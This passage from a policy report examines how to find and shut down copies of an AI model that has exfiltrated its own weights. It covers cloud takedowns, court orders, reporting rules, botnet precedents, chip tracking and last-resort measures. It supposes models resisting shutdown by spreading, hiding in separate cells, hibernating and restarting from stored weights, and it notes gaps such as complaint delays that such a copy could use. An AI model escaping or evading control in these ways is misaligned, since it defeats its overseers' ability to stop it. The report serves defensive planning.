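A provider that finds a copy can first cut the machine's network connection, which stops the copy from acting or spreading, and then save the machine's disk and memory for investigators. Deleting the machine at once would be a mistake, because this data may show where other copies are and who paid for them. If the customer uses confidential computing, the provider can't read the memory but can still cut the connection. Before shutting the machine down, the provider can also look for other accounts with the same payment details or log-in addresses.

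The ordinary complaints procedure could warn the copy. AWS often forwards a complaint to the customer, and says it may block the customer's machines if it gets no reply within 24 hours. This makes sense when the customer is a company that doesn't know it has been hacked. But if the customer is the escaped model, it could send a terabyte of weights elsewhere ten times in those 24 hours on a one-gigabit connection.

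Many hosts are much slower than that. In January 2019 abuse.ch, a Swiss project that reports malware sites to the companies hosting them, reported that removal took more than eight days on average, and over a month on some large Chinese networks. Preparation helps a lot. Microsoft said that when it and its partners were fighting the criminal network TrickBot in October 2020, they could identify a new server, work out the legal steps and have the host disable it in less than three hours.

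### What courts and governments can order

If the provider refused, the developer could go to court. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge order a seizure in extraordinary circumstances, without warning the other side, to keep a trade secret from spreading. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days. The law fits theft by a human fairly well, but it is harder to apply to a model that copied itself out, because it is aimed at people and companies that take secrets, and there may be no such person or company. If the developer published the weights by mistake, a judge might also doubt that they were still secret.

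The police can ask for a warrant to seize a server used in a crime. Since December 2016, a US rule has let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many court districts. In December 2023, the FBI used court orders to delete Chinese hackers' software from hundreds of American routers whose owners had not noticed it. The FBI could presumably seek similar orders to delete copies of a model from hacked servers.

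Governments can only shut down escaped copies if someone tells them about the escape. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists laws and policies that now mention loss of control, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The EU code asks developers to report a theft or self-copying of weights to the European Commission's AI Office within five days. Each hop in Palisade's replication chain took less than an hour on average. The California law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its definitions mostly cover escapes that have already hurt someone. China's rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), require AI services that detect misuse to stop it promptly and inform the authorities. All these reports go to governments,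 so someone would still have to contact the company whose machine is running the copy.

### Why removing one copy may not end the matter

In the best case, the developer finds the only running copy soon after it starts. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this period the self-exfiltration window, when the system is capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. Shutting down a single data centre is among the mildest measures in the framework, and at this stage it could be enough. The next level includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, and the most severe is cutting off power on a large scale. Gruetzemacher expects the step up from one data centre to be abrupt, because an AI that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many.

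If several copies are running, their hosts have to shut them down at nearly the same time. Any copy left running could send the weights to a new host within hours, and might have learned how investigators found the others. The provider slowest to handle complaints would therefore determine how soon all the copies could be stopped. That provider also has little incentive to hurry, since it loses a paying customer while most of the benefit goes to other people.

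Shutting down copies hosted abroad can take even longer. Police usually request evidence held in another country through legal assistance treaties, and a 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. Countries in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime run 24-hour contact points for urgent cases, but these mainly help to preserve data until the formal request arrives. A foreign provider can act faster by enforcing its own terms of service, if it wants to.

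Governments may also disagree about who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that suspected an American operation might hesitate to help the United States stop it.

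Stored copies are the hardest to deal with. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that proving someone has deleted a model's weights is an unsolved problem. Even ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett concludes that it is far easier not to train a dangerous model than to contain one. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

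Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must remove the threat before they lift any restrictions, since otherwise they would face the same threat again. An AI that expected a shutdown could set a stored copy to restart once the restrictions ended. The only sure remedy Gruetzemacher offers is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. This would be easy for a few rented nodes, because the provider can wipe their disks and nobody depends on those particular machines, but it would be extraordinarily expensive for the whole internet.

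### What happened to botnets

Police and technology companies have long experience removing hostile software from many machines across many countries. Their usual targets are botnets, which criminals control from a fairly small number of servers. The table shows five well-known cases.

| Network | Date of action | What the action achieved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus | June 2014 | The FBI and partners took control of a network of 500,000 to 1 million computers | A new variant appeared within weeks, but the network never regained its size |
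| TrickBot | October 2020 | Microsoft and partners disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified | It stayed active until its operators shut it down in early 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Police from eight countries took over several hundred servers, and removed the software from victims' computers in April | It returned in November 2021 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | The FBI redirected more than 700,000 infected computers to its own servers and sent them an uninstaller | New attacks began in December 2023 |
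| Lumma | May 2025 | Microsoft and law enforcement seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains | Activity was close to its old level within about two months |

Four of the five were active within a year of the action, and only Gameover Zeus stayed small. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often networks recover in general. They show that a takedown can remove most of a network in days, but that the effect is often temporary if its operators stay free. Emotet came back through computers that TrickBot still controlled, so an incomplete takedown of one network helped to revive another.

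The botnet's operators could rebuild because they still had their code, much as an escaped model could restart from stored weights. Police can at least try to arrest a botnet's operators. If a model copied itself out without human help, there may be nobody to arrest, and any surviving copy could do the rebuilding itself.

Rebuilding would be harder for a large model, though, because most Windows computers can't run one, whereas Emotet could run on almost any of them. Investigators who had removed one copy would also know roughly what kind of machine to watch. The fast returns in the table are therefore a better guide to small models on hacked PCs than to frontier models in data centres.

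### Limiting a rogue model and removing it

In 2024, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, started an argument on an AI safety forum about how far efforts to shut down copies could go. The post predicts that a model able to support itself and avoid detection would be "unkillable" once it leaked. People could download it again, or it could hibernate on local computers, and it would only have to survive in one place to spread again.

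A critic replied that an escaped model would operate on the margins of society, constantly evading attempts to find it. It would also have far less computing power than the leading laboratories, so it would fall further behind them unless it could improve itself as fast as they improved their models. If it ever spent millions of dollars on computing, it would amount to a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to detect. The critic considered it a real but smaller problem, like North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China.

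The participant who pointed to the many untracked GPUs in private hands agreed that the world could limit a rogue model's scale, but doubted it could remove the model completely. The AI could pay people to buy GPUs for it. It could run small sites in ordinary offices and organise them as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

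These positions are compatible, because one is mainly about how large a rogue model can grow and the other about whether any of it survives. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of 100 independent cells. They will remove about 95, which is a great success if the aim is to limit the model's scale. But their chance of removing all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The operation can then start new cells, and its size over time depends on how quickly it does so and how long each one lasts:

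cells running ≈ new cells per day × average lifetime in days

Intruders in Mandiant's cases lasted a median of 14 days before being discovered. If cells lasted as long and had the same chance of being discovered each day, their average lifetime would be about 20 days, and an AI that started one cell a day would have about 20 running. Cutting the median to one day would reduce that to one or two. Faster detection proportionally reduces the number of running cells, but the AI is gone for good only if it can no longer start new ones.

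Even 20 cells could do serious damage. If each had a node of eight B300s and ran a model the size of Mistral Large 4, together they could support about 3,000 agents, more than twice as many as METR counted in July. The critic is probably right that with only 160 GPUs they couldn't keep up with the leading laboratories by training better models, but breaking into companies takes much less computing.

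The participants also disagreed about how much a small number of surviving copies would matter if governments wanted to slow AI development. The critic thought a world capable of pausing AI could easily restrict rogue models too. An opponent guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work, since they could keep improving while the laboratories waited. Another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%. AIs that behaved like small businesses and caused no obvious harm might not provoke much of a response.

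### Controls on the chips

Shutting down cloud accounts doesn't stop a copy running on hardware that no cloud provider controls. Governments could instead try to control the chips by registering who owns each one, checking where it is, or requiring a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep working.

A location check can use the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within t seconds can be no further away than

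d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the signal. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another device could answer for it.

The US Chip Security Act would be the first law to require something of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, and it is one of three bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence package in December. News reports disagree about what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as mandatory, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch.

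The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes it as requiring a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether an exported chip has gone somewhere illegal. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count as one. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move its chips before the inspectors arrived, and says inspections should be random or at very short notice.

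Tracking chips seems to be more technically feasible than the industry has suggested. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that of course they could do it, but they never put this in writing. On 30 November, according to Eastland, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

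Expiring licences for chips have made much less progress. A 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. No US law requires this, and no major GPU on sale seems to work this way. NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that its chips should never have a kill switch, because hackers could use it too. Letting licences expire would also be a slow way to shut chips down. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, a chip would keep working for 15 days on average after the authorities decided not to renew its licence.

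Location checks and licences would help most against an operator with smuggled chips in a hidden building, who is more likely to be a government-backed thief than a model that has just copied itself out. The bill is meant to stop chips from reaching China, so a copy running in an approved data centre in Virginia or Frankfurt would pass every location check. If the copy were on a hacked server, the legitimate owner would keep renewing the licence. A registry could be more useful, since investigators could use it to identify which owners of suitable servers to warn.

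The bill would also miss most chips already in use and all those that stay in the United States, because it covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad after the rules take effect, probably in late 2027. In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. If 1% of them ended up outside monitored data centres, that would be 40,000 GPUs, or 5,000 nodes. There is no reliable count of how many actually have.

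Barnett also thinks existing chips are much harder to track than new ones, and recommends that the next generation have location checks that owners can't switch off. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes tracking easier for now. To keep it that way, Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent from the cloud instead. A provider could then cut those buyers off, but a rogue model would also have more machines to rent.

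### Last-resort measures

Some researchers have considered attacking the infrastructure that a rogue AI depends on if it had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of governments. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three measures for RAND, a US research organisation that advises governments. He chose measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

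The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions. The effect on data centres is very uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce its strength about tenfold. The attack could also cripple power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

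Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. One option is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting networks would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

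Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies already loaded on GPUs would keep running, though they couldn't reach the outside world, and people would have to find and delete them without being able to coordinate online.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove its copies. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A hunter/killer might need as much freedom as its target to defeat it, and could then itself escape control. Its operators could, however, give it whole data centres, an advantage over a rogue AI limited to whatever machines it could get.

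Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis so that they can respond locally. He did not assess local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but suggests they would be the better option whenever authorities know where the AI is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres. They warn that if it has spread to consumer hardware or a botnet, finding every machine could be impossible.
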